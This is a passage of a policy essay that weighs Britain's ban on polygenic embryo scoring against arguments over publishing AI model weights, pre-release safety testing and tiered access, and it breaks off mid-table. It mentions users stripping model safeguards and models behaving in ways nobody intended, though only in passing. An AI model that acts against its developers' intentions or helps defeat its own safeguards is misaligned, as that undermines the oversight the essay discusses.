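But some couples stand to gain much more than average. If a disease affects 5% of the population and one parent has it, picking the lowest-scoring of five embryos reduces the child's risk from 10.0% to 5.8% in the model. Many parents would reasonably want that reduction, but British law denies it to them, as it does to everyone else.

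*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, questions what these percentages measure. In its simulation of selection against obesity, defined as a body mass index above 40, choosing among ten embryos cut the number of obese people by nearly 45% but lowered the average index by only about one point. Most cases lie just above the threshold, so a small reduction moves many of them below it, but someone who goes from 41 to 40 still has nearly all the same health problems. Cancer is different because a person either has a malignant tumour or does not. The value of halving a risk therefore depends on the disease, and it is uncertain for schizophrenia, which may be one end of a spectrum.

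The HFEA's advisers concluded in June 2024 that the absolute risks would be small in most cases and that scores describe populations rather than individuals. ESHRE, the European fertility society, likewise calls individual predictions highly unreliable. The British advisers also expected PGT-P to leave couples with fewer usable embryos and so a lower chance of a baby. That depends on how parents use the ranking. Couples who transfer the top-scoring embryo first and freeze the others keep nearly all their chances, but those who reject embryos over a disease that may never develop could end up childless. The worry is realistic. Lencz and colleagues note that in the first published case of PGT-P, the couple decided to transfer none of their embryos, although some had normal scores.

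For a trait such as IQ, the expected gain from picking the top-scoring embryo is easy to calculate:

gain = *i* × σ × √(*v*/2)

Here *v* is the share of the variation in the trait that the score explains. The formula halves *v* because siblings differ genetically about half as much as strangers do. The standard deviation of IQ, σ, is 15 points. The remaining term, *i*, is how far above average the best of several random draws is expected to be, which is 1.16 for five embryos.

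The Infinitesimal puts *v* at 4.9% for the IQ score it treated as current, and at 14% for the best score that sibling studies suggest is possible. With five embryos and the current score, the gain is 1.16 × 15 × √0.0245, or about 2.7 points. The results for other numbers of embryos are below.

| Embryos | IQ gain if the score explains 4.9% | IQ gain if the score explains 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
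| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 7.4 |

These figures agree with the published ones. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres of height. The Infinitesimal's own simulation estimated a gain of about six IQ points with ten embryos and a perfected polygenic score. For comparison, a person's IQ test result changes by about eight points on average when they retake the test after a month.

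The companies promise larger gains. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that a scientist at the American start-up Herasight said in 2025 that customers could raise their children's IQ by up to nine points. By the formula above, a score would have to explain about 30% of the variation to give an average gain of nine points from ten embryos, or 21% with twenty embryos. The ceiling of 14% may be too low, because short intelligence tests are imprecise, which hides some of the genetic effect. The claim was also "up to" nine points, which a lucky couple with many embryos could reach. Still, the typical customer should expect much less.

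Even a correct average is a poor guide to how one child will turn out. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the 2019 study tested height predictions in 28 real families with grown children. The child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the family average in five.

*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* also reports that Herasight said most people gain one to four years of healthy life. The piece tested the company's longevity index on a set of twenty embryos, and the best one gained 1.66 years. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, which announced scores for 17 diseases, concedes that customers can hardly judge their results unless companies validate their scores and are open about their methods.

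### Why forbid the test instead of warning people

The obvious alternative to a ban is good counselling, which the reply to Thompson in BioNews recommends and which Robertson's theory would allow a state to require. The argument for a ban is that parents are unusually badly placed to learn from experience whether the scores work. Parents who buy a schizophrenia score wait twenty years or more to find out whether their child develops the condition, and a healthy child doesn't show that the score worked, since 99 in 100 would have been healthy anyway. A company will therefore have satisfied customers even if its scores are worthless.

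Meanwhile, the burdens on parents are immediate. They pay for the test, and some may take on the physical risks of extra rounds of IVF in search of a better embryo. ASRM expects some to feel torn about transferring an embryo that a company has ranked as second-rate. It says that patients should be free to choose but that autonomy alone cannot justify widespread use of an unsettled technology.

A second argument for a ban is that a rule limited to health would be hard to police. Once a laboratory has read an embryo's DNA, it can use the same data to produce a score for diabetes or for intelligence. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, Martschenko and Trejo find it hard to justify denying selection to a parent with Crohn's disease or schizophrenia, but they fear that without strong regulation, allowing it will lead to selection for athleticism or skin tone.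 A legislature that shares this fear can ban the test itself instead of supervising every calculation.

The ban also restricts parents relatively little. They can still have children, and under Robertson's narrower reading of P1, a couple who will reproduce anyway have only a weak claim to have their embryos ranked.

Together these points make a good case against selling PGT-P now, but a weaker one for banning it without a review date, because the scores may improve. They also conflict with the fear of a genetic elite, because scores that predict poorly waste customers' money but cannot produce an elite. If the scores come to predict well, an elite becomes more plausible and the complaint about wasted money weakens. An opponent of PGT-P can use each argument at a different stage of the technology, but not both at full strength against the same test.

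### Objections that better scores would not remove

The American philosopher Michael Sandel set out the best-known of these in *The Case against Perfection*, a 2004 essay that he later expanded into a book. Sandel thinks parents should appreciate children as gifts, which means accepting that they did not design them. In his view, parents who select a child's talents are trying to control what good parents leave open. He thinks this attitude spoils the relationship even if the child suffers no harm, because the parents' wish to improve the child crowds out their acceptance of her.

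Sandel does not object to medicine, because healing a sick child lets her natural abilities flourish. His argument therefore applies much more clearly to selecting embryos by IQ scores than by diabetes scores. It is less clear whether his exception for medicine covers selection against disease, because choosing a different embryo does not heal anyone.

Defenders of parental choice answer with Agar's comparison between genes and upbringing, arguing that if parents may hire a tutor, they may also select an embryo for intelligence. Sandel accepts the comparison but concludes that intensive, competitive parenting is objectionable too. His position is consistent, but it weakens the case for a ban, since no liberal state forbids parents to hire tutors. The philosopher Frances Kamm adds that parents can want something good for a child without wanting mastery for its own sake, and that a bad attitude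 does not by itself make an act impermissible. Sandel may well be right about how parents should think, but a state that accepts P2 could not put his view into law.

He has another argument that does not depend on parents' attitudes. People who regard their talents as luck have a reason to share their rewards with the less lucky. If parents begin to choose their children's talents, successful people may stop thinking of themselves as lucky, and solidarity may decline. A neutral state could act on this argument because it concerns effects on other people, but nobody has tested the prediction yet.

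The disability critique is that if parents routinely reject embryos with a certain condition, people who live with it may conclude that society would prefer them not to exist. ASRM mentions the practical concern that when fewer people have a condition, research funding may fall and doctors may lose experience in treating it.

Savulescu replies that preventing a disability is compatible with full respect for disabled people. Few would say that a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida insults people who have it. The comparison is imperfect because folic acid protects a child who will be born in any case, while selection produces a different child. It still shows that people can want to avoid a condition without contempt for those who have it. Even without contempt, support for disabled people might decline, but a state can protect their services and research budgets directly.

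The critique also counts against the British system. The HFEA decides which conditions are serious enough to test for, and BioNews' *Embryo testing* warns in its subtitle that "drawing lines risks devaluing the disabled". An official list is a public judgement by the state, unlike many separate decisions by parents. Clinics must also not prefer an embryo with a known abnormality that carries a significant risk of a serious condition. If deafness counts as serious, deaf parents are not allowed to choose a deaf child. Anyone who applies the critique consistently would have to either forbid far more testing than Britain does or leave the judgement to families.

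Unequal access becomes a stronger objection as prediction improves. Martschenko and Trejo note that one IVF cycle in the United States costs tens of thousands of dollars, that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, does not cover it, and that testing the embryos adds thousands more. They warn that social inequalities could turn into biological ones if the scores become accurate. A founder of one testing company has already talked about a tool that would triple a child's chance of admission to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

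Defenders reply that the state should pay. According to PoliticsHome, Dominic Cummings, then an adviser at Britain's education department, suggested in 2014 that a national health system should fund selection for intelligence for everybody, so that it would not be reserved for the rich. Public money would remove the price barrier, but the scores would still work less well for people whose ancestry is missing from the research data, and a woman who produces only two embryos would still have little choice. At a gain of two or three IQ points, neither problem would have much effect on society, so for now the objection is mainly a reason to watch how accurate the scores become. A ban does not produce equality either if rich people can get round it.

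### How couples got round the ban

In December 2025, The Guardian reported that British couples were ranking their embryos by predicted IQ, height and health. A couple would have a legal test, PGT-A, at a British clinic. Newer versions of the test often sequence each embryo's genome, according to BioNews. The couple would then ask for the raw data, send it to an American company for scoring, and tell the clinic which embryo they wanted.

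Cristina Hickman, who founded the London clinic Avenues, drew the regulator's attention to the practice. She writes in BioNews that two patients told the clinic what they had done. The clinic could not interpret the scores or advise on them, though it remained responsible for the patients' care. Technical progress is making the practice easier. Herasight says its newer method lets parents use polygenic screening without a laboratory that offers specialised embryo genotyping.

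Hickman says that these patients had a right to the data under the General Data Protection Regulation, and that the laboratory would have broken the law by refusing to provide it. Thompson says that data about an embryo is not the patient's personal data if nobody can lawfully use it for treatment decisions in Britain, so patients have no automatic right to it. According to a reply to him in BioNews, it is doubtful that a restriction on clinical use can cancel a right of access, and neither the courts nor the data protection regulator has given definitive guidance. Thompson's argument looks odd, because whether information is about a person does not normally depend on what a doctor may do with it. A better argument for his position is that the embryo is not the patient.

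Even if patients are allowed to have the data, the HFEA says that clinics may not act on the results. Licence condition T88 forbids a clinic to transfer an embryo if it, or material removed from it, has undergone a genetic test that the HFEA has not expressly authorised. Thompson concludes that having the analysis done abroad makes no difference, and that a clinician who acts on a preference based on PGT-P acts unlawfully.

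Read literally, the condition may go further than he suggests, because it applies to the embryo's history regardless of the patient's reasons. If scoring a data file in America counts as a test, every embryo in the batch has had an unauthorised test, and the clinic could not transfer even the one it would have chosen itself. If scoring a file does not count, because no laboratory has handled the embryo again, T88 may not cover the practice. This is an inference from the wording, and no court appears to have settled the question.

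Clinics often cannot tell whether a patient has chosen an embryo by its score. Hickman explains that a clinic's consent form routinely asks whether the patient has a preference before an embryo is thawed, and the law does not require the patient to give a reason. After PGT-A, the remaining embryos all have the right number of chromosomes, so the clinic may have little medical ground for insisting on a different one. Hickman told the press that she could not imagine a judge ordering a patient to accept embryo three when the patient had asked for embryo one. The ban therefore penalises patients for being honest with their doctor, because a couple can get the embryo they want if they keep quiet about their scores, but the clinic would be in breach if they mentioned them and it agreed.

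As Thompson accepts, couples can also go overseas for both the testing and the treatment. The law controls what happens in a clinic, but the valuable part of the test is a computer file, which can be sent across borders as easily as a model's weights.

### The case for changing the law

Hickman wants Parliament to legalise and regulate PGT-P for health. Licensed clinics would have to provide counselling, explain their methods and be accountable for mistakes. She opposes selection for intelligence or appearance and calls some of the American advertising deeply unethical. Her main complaint is that prohibition has created two classes of patient, since those who can afford it can use foreign companies, without any professional help, while others cannot use PGT-P at all.

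She also argues that British fertility law has changed before when it no longer served patients. Parliament ended anonymity for sperm and egg donors in 2005. In 2015 it legalised mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty mitochondria with a donor's. It later extended the limit on storing eggs and embryos from ten years to as many as 55. Mitochondrial donation is the most useful precedent because it also involved a new genetic technique, and Parliament allowed it only under strict rules.

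Hickman has an interest in the outcome because she runs a clinic that could offer the service, but her description of the loophole is credible, and the regulator disputes her only on the law. She goes too far in calling the ban unenforceable. Her evidence is two patients, and British clinics do not advertise PGT-P or include it in their packages. The ban may therefore keep the practice rare even if it does not stop determined couples.

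Her proposal also would not enforce the line she wants to draw between health scores and IQ scores, a weakness she does not address. If patients can now send a file abroad for a forbidden diabetes score, they could do the same for a forbidden IQ score after the reform, and the clinic would still not know why they preferred a particular embryo. Legalisation would have some benefit, because it would bring couples who only want health scores back under medical supervision.

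The case for reform is strongest for families like the one in the model above, where a parent has the disease and selection might lower the child's risk by four percentage points. Parliament could add a narrow purpose to the Act for these families and require clinics to follow the children's health, which would begin to supply the missing evidence. Thompson says parts of the Act are out of date, but that any wider use of embryo testing needs the same parliamentary scrutiny as the existing rules received.

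## The case for letting anyone download model weights

A British clinic may test an embryo only for purposes Parliament has listed, but an American developer generally needs nobody's permission to publish a model's weights. In June 2026, federal officials encouraged companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release, but the system was voluntary, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

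People who oppose restrictions on releasing model weights give two main kinds of reason. One is that people have a right to own, use or publish a model, even when a particular release does nobody much good. The other is that open release does more good than harm. The case for parental choice in embryo selection is mainly about liberty, so it can support only the first kind of reason, and the second needs its own evidence.

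### Owning a model instead of renting one

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic let people use their models for a time, under rules that the companies write and can tighten. If AI becomes central to the future, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" (farmers who owned their land) and "corporate serfs".

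Two months earlier, on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that the order came without warning in a secret letter, and that Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone, including Americans. Neither the company nor the government could have cut off customers who had the models on their own computers instead of renting access. The episode also complicates Alexander's picture of the AI company as a lord, because Anthropic was taking orders from the state.

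Owning a model is less secure than owning land. Most people would have to rent the hardware to run the largest models, and the hardware's owner could cut them off too. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open one, and notes that people with open weights can use the model but cannot become a frontier laboratory. Users can therefore keep the model they have forever, but they depend on a company choosing to release a newer one. Alexander says there are other ways to avoid serfdom, though they are fewer and harder. He is neutral on open weights and would wait for harm to appear before restricting them.

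Howard (2023) made an earlier version of the argument, mostly about power, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He notes that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service. The few organisations with full access then gain a large advantage over everyone else, and a company whose model handles most of the information people see can shape what they believe. A licensing board would decide which organisations get full access. Howard would regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, but not the development of models.

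Howard's fear of a licensing board is close to Nozick's objection to central decisions. It is more persuasive against a rule that keeps every strong model closed than against one that holds back a few dangerous models. Howard also distinguishes developing a model from using it, but release does not fit neatly into either category. He argues that development cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But publishing a model lets strangers use it, often offline, where a regulator who oversees use may never find them.

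### A right to compute

Montana has turned part of the ownership argument into law. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfil a compelling government interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest that American courts apply to laws burdening constitutional rights.

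Suppose Montana made it a crime to possess any model whose owner had removed its safeguards, and a court accepted that weights are a computational resource. Preventing cyberattacks would surely count as a compelling interest. But the ban would also apply to a novelist who removed the safeguards because the model kept refusing to write violent scenes, so the court might well find it too broad. A ban on models fine-tuned specifically to break into computers would have a better chance of being upheld.

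The law creates a presumptive right, like Robertson's procreative liberty, but a narrower one than its name suggests. It covers owning and using but does not mention publishing, so it protects the person who downloads a model more clearly than the developer who releases one. It protects only lawful purposes, and a legislature can outlaw more of them. As a state law, it also cannot bind the federal government, so it would not have stopped the Commerce Department's order.

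Three Republican legislators in New Hampshire proposed a constitutional amendment stating that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025) records that the House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

Developers need a right to publish weights, and the most ambitious argument for one rests on the First Amendment, which forbids the US government to abridge the freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, officials who want to stop a release have to justify doing so in court, even if the benefits of the release are small.

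The argument that code is speech comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused him permission to publish it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable text of a program, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court then withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the most famous case for the argument is not binding precedent.

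Two other appeals courts took up the question soon afterwards. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can exchange ideas through code, but it still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

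Rozenshtein (2024), who also co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights fall outside these cases. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even a skilled engineer cannot read its weights, which are a long list of numbers. People mainly use weights to tell a machine what to do. Supporters of the speech claim might answer that weights convey information about the model. Rozenshtein replies with an old joke by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank is to rob one. He argues that everything would count as speech if a thing only had to convey information about itself.

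Rozenshtein generally supports open models, which makes his conclusion more credible. He also allows exceptions to it. If someone released weights to protest AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win. Users may have rights as well, since a government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He thinks most users do not need the weights, because they use hosted models. That argument looks weaker now that a Commerce Department order has taken two hosted models away from everybody, although customers could still turn to other companies.

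Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want the government to restrict dangerous models and agree with Rozenshtein about weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss. They expect a licensing scheme with proper procedures to survive as an "administrative prior restraint" (a requirement to get official approval before publication), even if courts decided that AI development or outputs were speech. A scheme that classified AI research papers as secret would be much harder to defend, because courts presume such bans are unconstitutional.

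EFF, which represented Bernstein, takes the opposite view. In its criticism of the order against Anthropic, it argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption, because people need such tools to speak freely. This argument is about what people do with weights rather than what the weights express, so it does not answer the objection that nobody can read them. EFF grants that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation.

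Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes the argument from the user's side, relying on the right to receive information, though he writes about model outputs, not weights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the postal service hold back a Chinese magazine until the addressee confirmed that he wanted it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to make a bookseller strictly liable for obscene books, because a bookseller afraid of liability would stock less and the public would have less to read.

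One can infer from Barthold's argument that *Lamont* would help an American who wants a Chinese model's weights, and that *Smith* would let a developer object to a ban on weights on behalf of its users. The argument's weak point is that a model can write and run attack software as well as inform, and a court could treat that ability as the Second Circuit treated the DVD program. Courts also have not established that a model's outputs are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument as a reason to dismiss a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and the case later settled.

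No court appears to have decided whether weights themselves are speech. The closest ruling came from the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued. The opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. A publisher must show that its code is expressive, and courts should consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain any of this. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun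 Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling still improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

Publishing the weights of a large commercial model would probably do badly under this test, since nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. A scientist who posts a small model so that colleagues can study how it represents grammar would do better, because the colleagues are discussing the weights themselves. Under the Third Circuit's approach, some publications of weights would count as speech, but there would be no general right to publish them.

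The Supreme Court may yet change the test. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed argues that the Third Circuit has split from *Junger*. On the company's reading of *Junger*, a court should first treat communicative code as speech and consider what the code does only when weighing the government's reasons. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The court has not yet said whether it will hear the case, and it could choose to take up only the petition's separate dispute over venue.

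Ordinary export rules already give developers some protection because they exempt widely disseminated software, according to the Harvard Law Review. The government could narrow that exemption, but it could not repeal a constitutional right.

### What the open letter claims

The fullest recent statement of the benefits is an open letter of July 24, 2026, which came out during talk of a ban on Chinese open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

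The launch version of the open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the French developer Mistral. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and, as sellers of closed models, had the most to gain from a crackdown on open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, about two days after the launch. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 on August 2, and the page that hosts the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 a day later. Amazon has since signed, but Anthropic has not, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published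 a separate reply.

The growing list of signatories shows that many businesses want open models, unsurprisingly, since many of them sell chips, computing power or products that run on such models. It is weaker evidence that the arguments are right. Signing was also easy for companies that sell closed models, because the letter does not commit anyone to release anything.

The signatories first compare downloadable model weights to open source software, which now supports most of the internet. Nobel and colleagues also questioned this comparison. It works fairly well for reuse, since people can adapt a downloaded model as they adapt a program, but less well for inspection, because nobody can simply read the weights as they would source code.

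They next claim that releasing weights widens access and lowers costs, because a start-up or a university can build on an existing model without training its own, and can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. This is the safest claim in the letter, because it follows almost directly from what downloading allows. However, it supports publishing efficient models for routine work more than it supports publishing the most capable one.

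Supporters claim that open weights create competition among developers, cloud providers, chip makers and application companies, which lowers prices and spreads the gains. This is plausible for companies that build on a model, but competition among developers still depends on someone paying to train each new model and then giving it away.

The signatories also make Alexander's ownership argument in business terms. They want customers to control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. A hospital, for example, could keep its patient records on its own machines.

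Supporters of open weights admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This gives up much of P5, the premise that mistakes are contained and can be corrected. They reply that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and respond to threats. That is a good reason to give defenders strong models. Whether everyone else should have them too depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, which is a matter of evidence.

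The letter goes further and presents openness as a possible route to safety. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The point about detection is strong, because a researcher with the weights can study a model's internal workings and run any test, while a customer sees only the answers. Repair is harder, because a criminal who has found a model with weak safeguards has no reason to replace it with a safer one, whereas the owners of a web server have every reason to install a new version when volunteers fix a flaw.

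The signatories add, correctly, that closed models can be breached. But this is an odd argument for publication. Stolen weights are dangerous because the thief has a copy that nobody else controls, and so does anyone who downloads published weights.

The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and opposes "premature restrictions". As in the argument for parental choice, the state would have to show harm before it acted, which reverses the British rule on embryo tests. The word "premature" suggests that the signatories could accept a restriction later, so they are not claiming an absolute right to publish. They also ask for public investment in datasets and evaluation tools and for wider access to computing power, which a government could provide whether or not it restricted release.

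In the passage that surprised Willison, the signatories defend distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. They call it a legitimate technique and want targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of broad limits. Distillation matters to the cost argument because it can give a cheap model some of the abilities of an expensive one.

### Do P1 and P2 carry over?

P1 is the premise that the choice is central to the chooser's own life. Running a model privately comes fairly close to satisfying it, because people ask models about illness, sex, faith and politics, and a copy at home lets them do so unobserved. Barthold cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which officers searched a suspected bookmaker's house, found pornographic films and arrested him for possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, declaring that a state has "no business telling a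 man, sitting alone in his own house," what to read or watch. Barthold concedes that the decision may rest more on the privacy of the home than on a right to information, but that rationale would equally cover someone who runs a model at home.

But some private choices, such as picking a model to sort receipts, are not central to a person's life in the way that having a child is. Under Robertson's narrower test, even a couple choosing the embryo with the higher height score had only a weak claim. The harm principle gives the private user a stronger claim, because her choice affects nobody else. It no longer supports her once she sends the model's output to other people, although the choice may matter just as much to her.

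P1 fails for developers. A company that publishes a model is making a commercial decision about what to supply to strangers, not a family decision. A hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model is also supplying others, however much she cares about it. The Third Circuit drew a similar line in the gun case. It saw nothing in the complaint to suggest that a limit on sharing files that would help other people make guns interfered with the plaintiffs' own claimed right to make them. Likewise, a developer barred from publishing its model can still run it.

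A developer can try to object to a ban on behalf of the users who would lose access to the model. *Smith* follows this pattern, and so does reproductive medicine, where a ban on a test applies to the clinic but takes a choice away from the parents. But Robertson would let the state require clinics to obtain informed consent, and Hickman wants PGT-P only in licensed clinics. If developers are in the same position as clinics, they can object to a ban that leaves users with no decent alternative, but they cannot claim a right to publish every model without any check.

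P2 is the premise that the state should stay neutral because people reasonably disagree about good lives. It applies well to AI users. One person wants a model that writes erotica, another wants one that argues from scripture, and a neutral state should not decide between them. But companies impose the restrictions Alexander complains about, and P2 constrains only the state. A company may offer a prudish model, just as a religious publisher may turn down a novel. P2 becomes relevant if the state outlaws open models, because people would then have only models that reflect the values of a few companies.

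P2 is less useful in the current dispute, which is mostly about hacking and biological weapons. A government can stop someone from shutting down a hospital's network without taking a position on what makes a good life. Neutrality rules out banning models because officials dislike their opinions, but it allows limits on dangerous abilities, as long as those limits are not a pretext for suppressing opinions.

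Pretexts are a danger, and P2 helps developers here too. In August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech when it blacklisted the company, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won*. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. The ruling concerned retaliation against a critic and did not settle whether weights are speech, but it shows how officials might abuse a power to block releases. EFF sensibly concludes that the rules must be rational and evenhanded, which supports published standards and access to a court but does not justify having no rules.

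### How much is left without the liberty premise

Someone who gives up the liberty arguments can still cite every benefit claimed in the letter, but she loses the presumption in favour of release. She has to compare benefits with harms, perhaps for each model separately, and ask whether a narrower arrangement could provide the same benefits. The assessments below are inferences from what each benefit requires.

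| Benefit | What it requires | Could something narrower supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Cheap models that handle routine work | Largely, if developers publish efficient models and hold back the most capable |
| Competition | Many companies able to build on strong models | Partly, through private licences, though a developer can refuse a rival |
| Research | Access to the weights themselves | Partly, through access for approved researchers, though somebody then has to choose them |
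| Defence | Models about as capable as the attackers' | Partly, through early access for defenders, though small organisations may miss out |
| Control over data | A copy on the user's own machines | Largely, with an older or smaller open model |

Defenders have already had to work with narrower access to models. EFF notes that Anthropic at first restricted Mythos to a handful of partners. It also reports security experts' complaint that the later export order kept developers from using the best models to fix weaknesses. Early access therefore helps the chosen partners but leaves out everyone the developer or government does not think to include.

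For most models, the benefits are enough to justify release. A model that transcribes doctors' notes offers clear gains and little danger, so nobody needs a theory of rights to defend releasing it. Losing the liberty premise matters for the few models that could do serious damage. A supporter who relies on benefits alone has to accept restrictions on such a model if its harms turn out to be larger than its benefits, and the letter's general claims about competition and cost are not enough to determine whether they are.

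Even if the government may stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, it needs a separate justification to search people's computers for copies they already have, or to punish someone who has only used one at home.

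## The case for testing models before release, and whether limits could be enforced

On July 27, 2026, three days after the industry letter defending open weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on the company's website. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting to outlaw open models to protect its own business. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights as a category, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

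### Why Amodei prefers tests to a ban

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights hardly matter to that danger, since such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He proposes tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

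Amodei proposes tests for a different danger, which is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways nobody intended. Open weights do matter here, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a published model. But he thinks forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would be useless, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He welcomes proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

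He agrees with much of the industry letter, including its points about competition and customers' control. But he rejects two claims he finds in it: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that wide access would help attackers more. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

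Amodei uses the word "necessarily", but in the passage Willison quotes, the signatories say only that open models "allow" a broad community to develop safeguards, so Amodei and the signatories may not be far apart on that point. Their disagreement about attackers and defenders is more serious, because the case for publishing a very capable model depends on who is right.

Amodei says rigorous testing should settle such questions, but testing can settle only part of this one. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but they cannot measure in the same way how fast a health service would respond. Tse and colleagues account for this by including a society's resilience in their risk thresholds. A model might be acceptable only in countries where suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Whoever sets the threshold has to judge the society as well as the model, which leaves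 more room for discretion than Amodei suggests.

Anthropic sells closed models, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks have accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. The accusation also has some merit when applied to the policies he does support. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow Chinese competitors, and a test would probably be harder for open models to pass, because testers must assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

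On the other hand, Anthropic would have to put its own models through the same test, and the letter's signatories also have money at stake. A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its argument carefully and not to let Anthropic, or any other developer, write the test, but it does not refute the argument.

### From a test result to a degree of access

Testing accomplishes little unless someone has decided how to act on each result. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed tiered release, in which a developer gives wider access to models it has shown to be safer. Evaluators would test what a model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as a cyberattack or the creation of a dangerous pathogen. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download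 it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data only with researchers it has approved. Others could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving its weights. Developers would not release a model that no arrangement could make safe.

The proposal doesn't specify the scores that would move a model from one tier to another. Government AI safety institutes would develop these thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry, and governments would enforce them. Özcan and colleagues admit that the institutes have different priorities, with Britain's focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications.

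Supporters of shared thresholds have a good example. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. At the time, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, so the comparison does not prove that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous, and there was no common test that could settle the question.

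The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 comes closer to a working rule. It sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | What the developer finds | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
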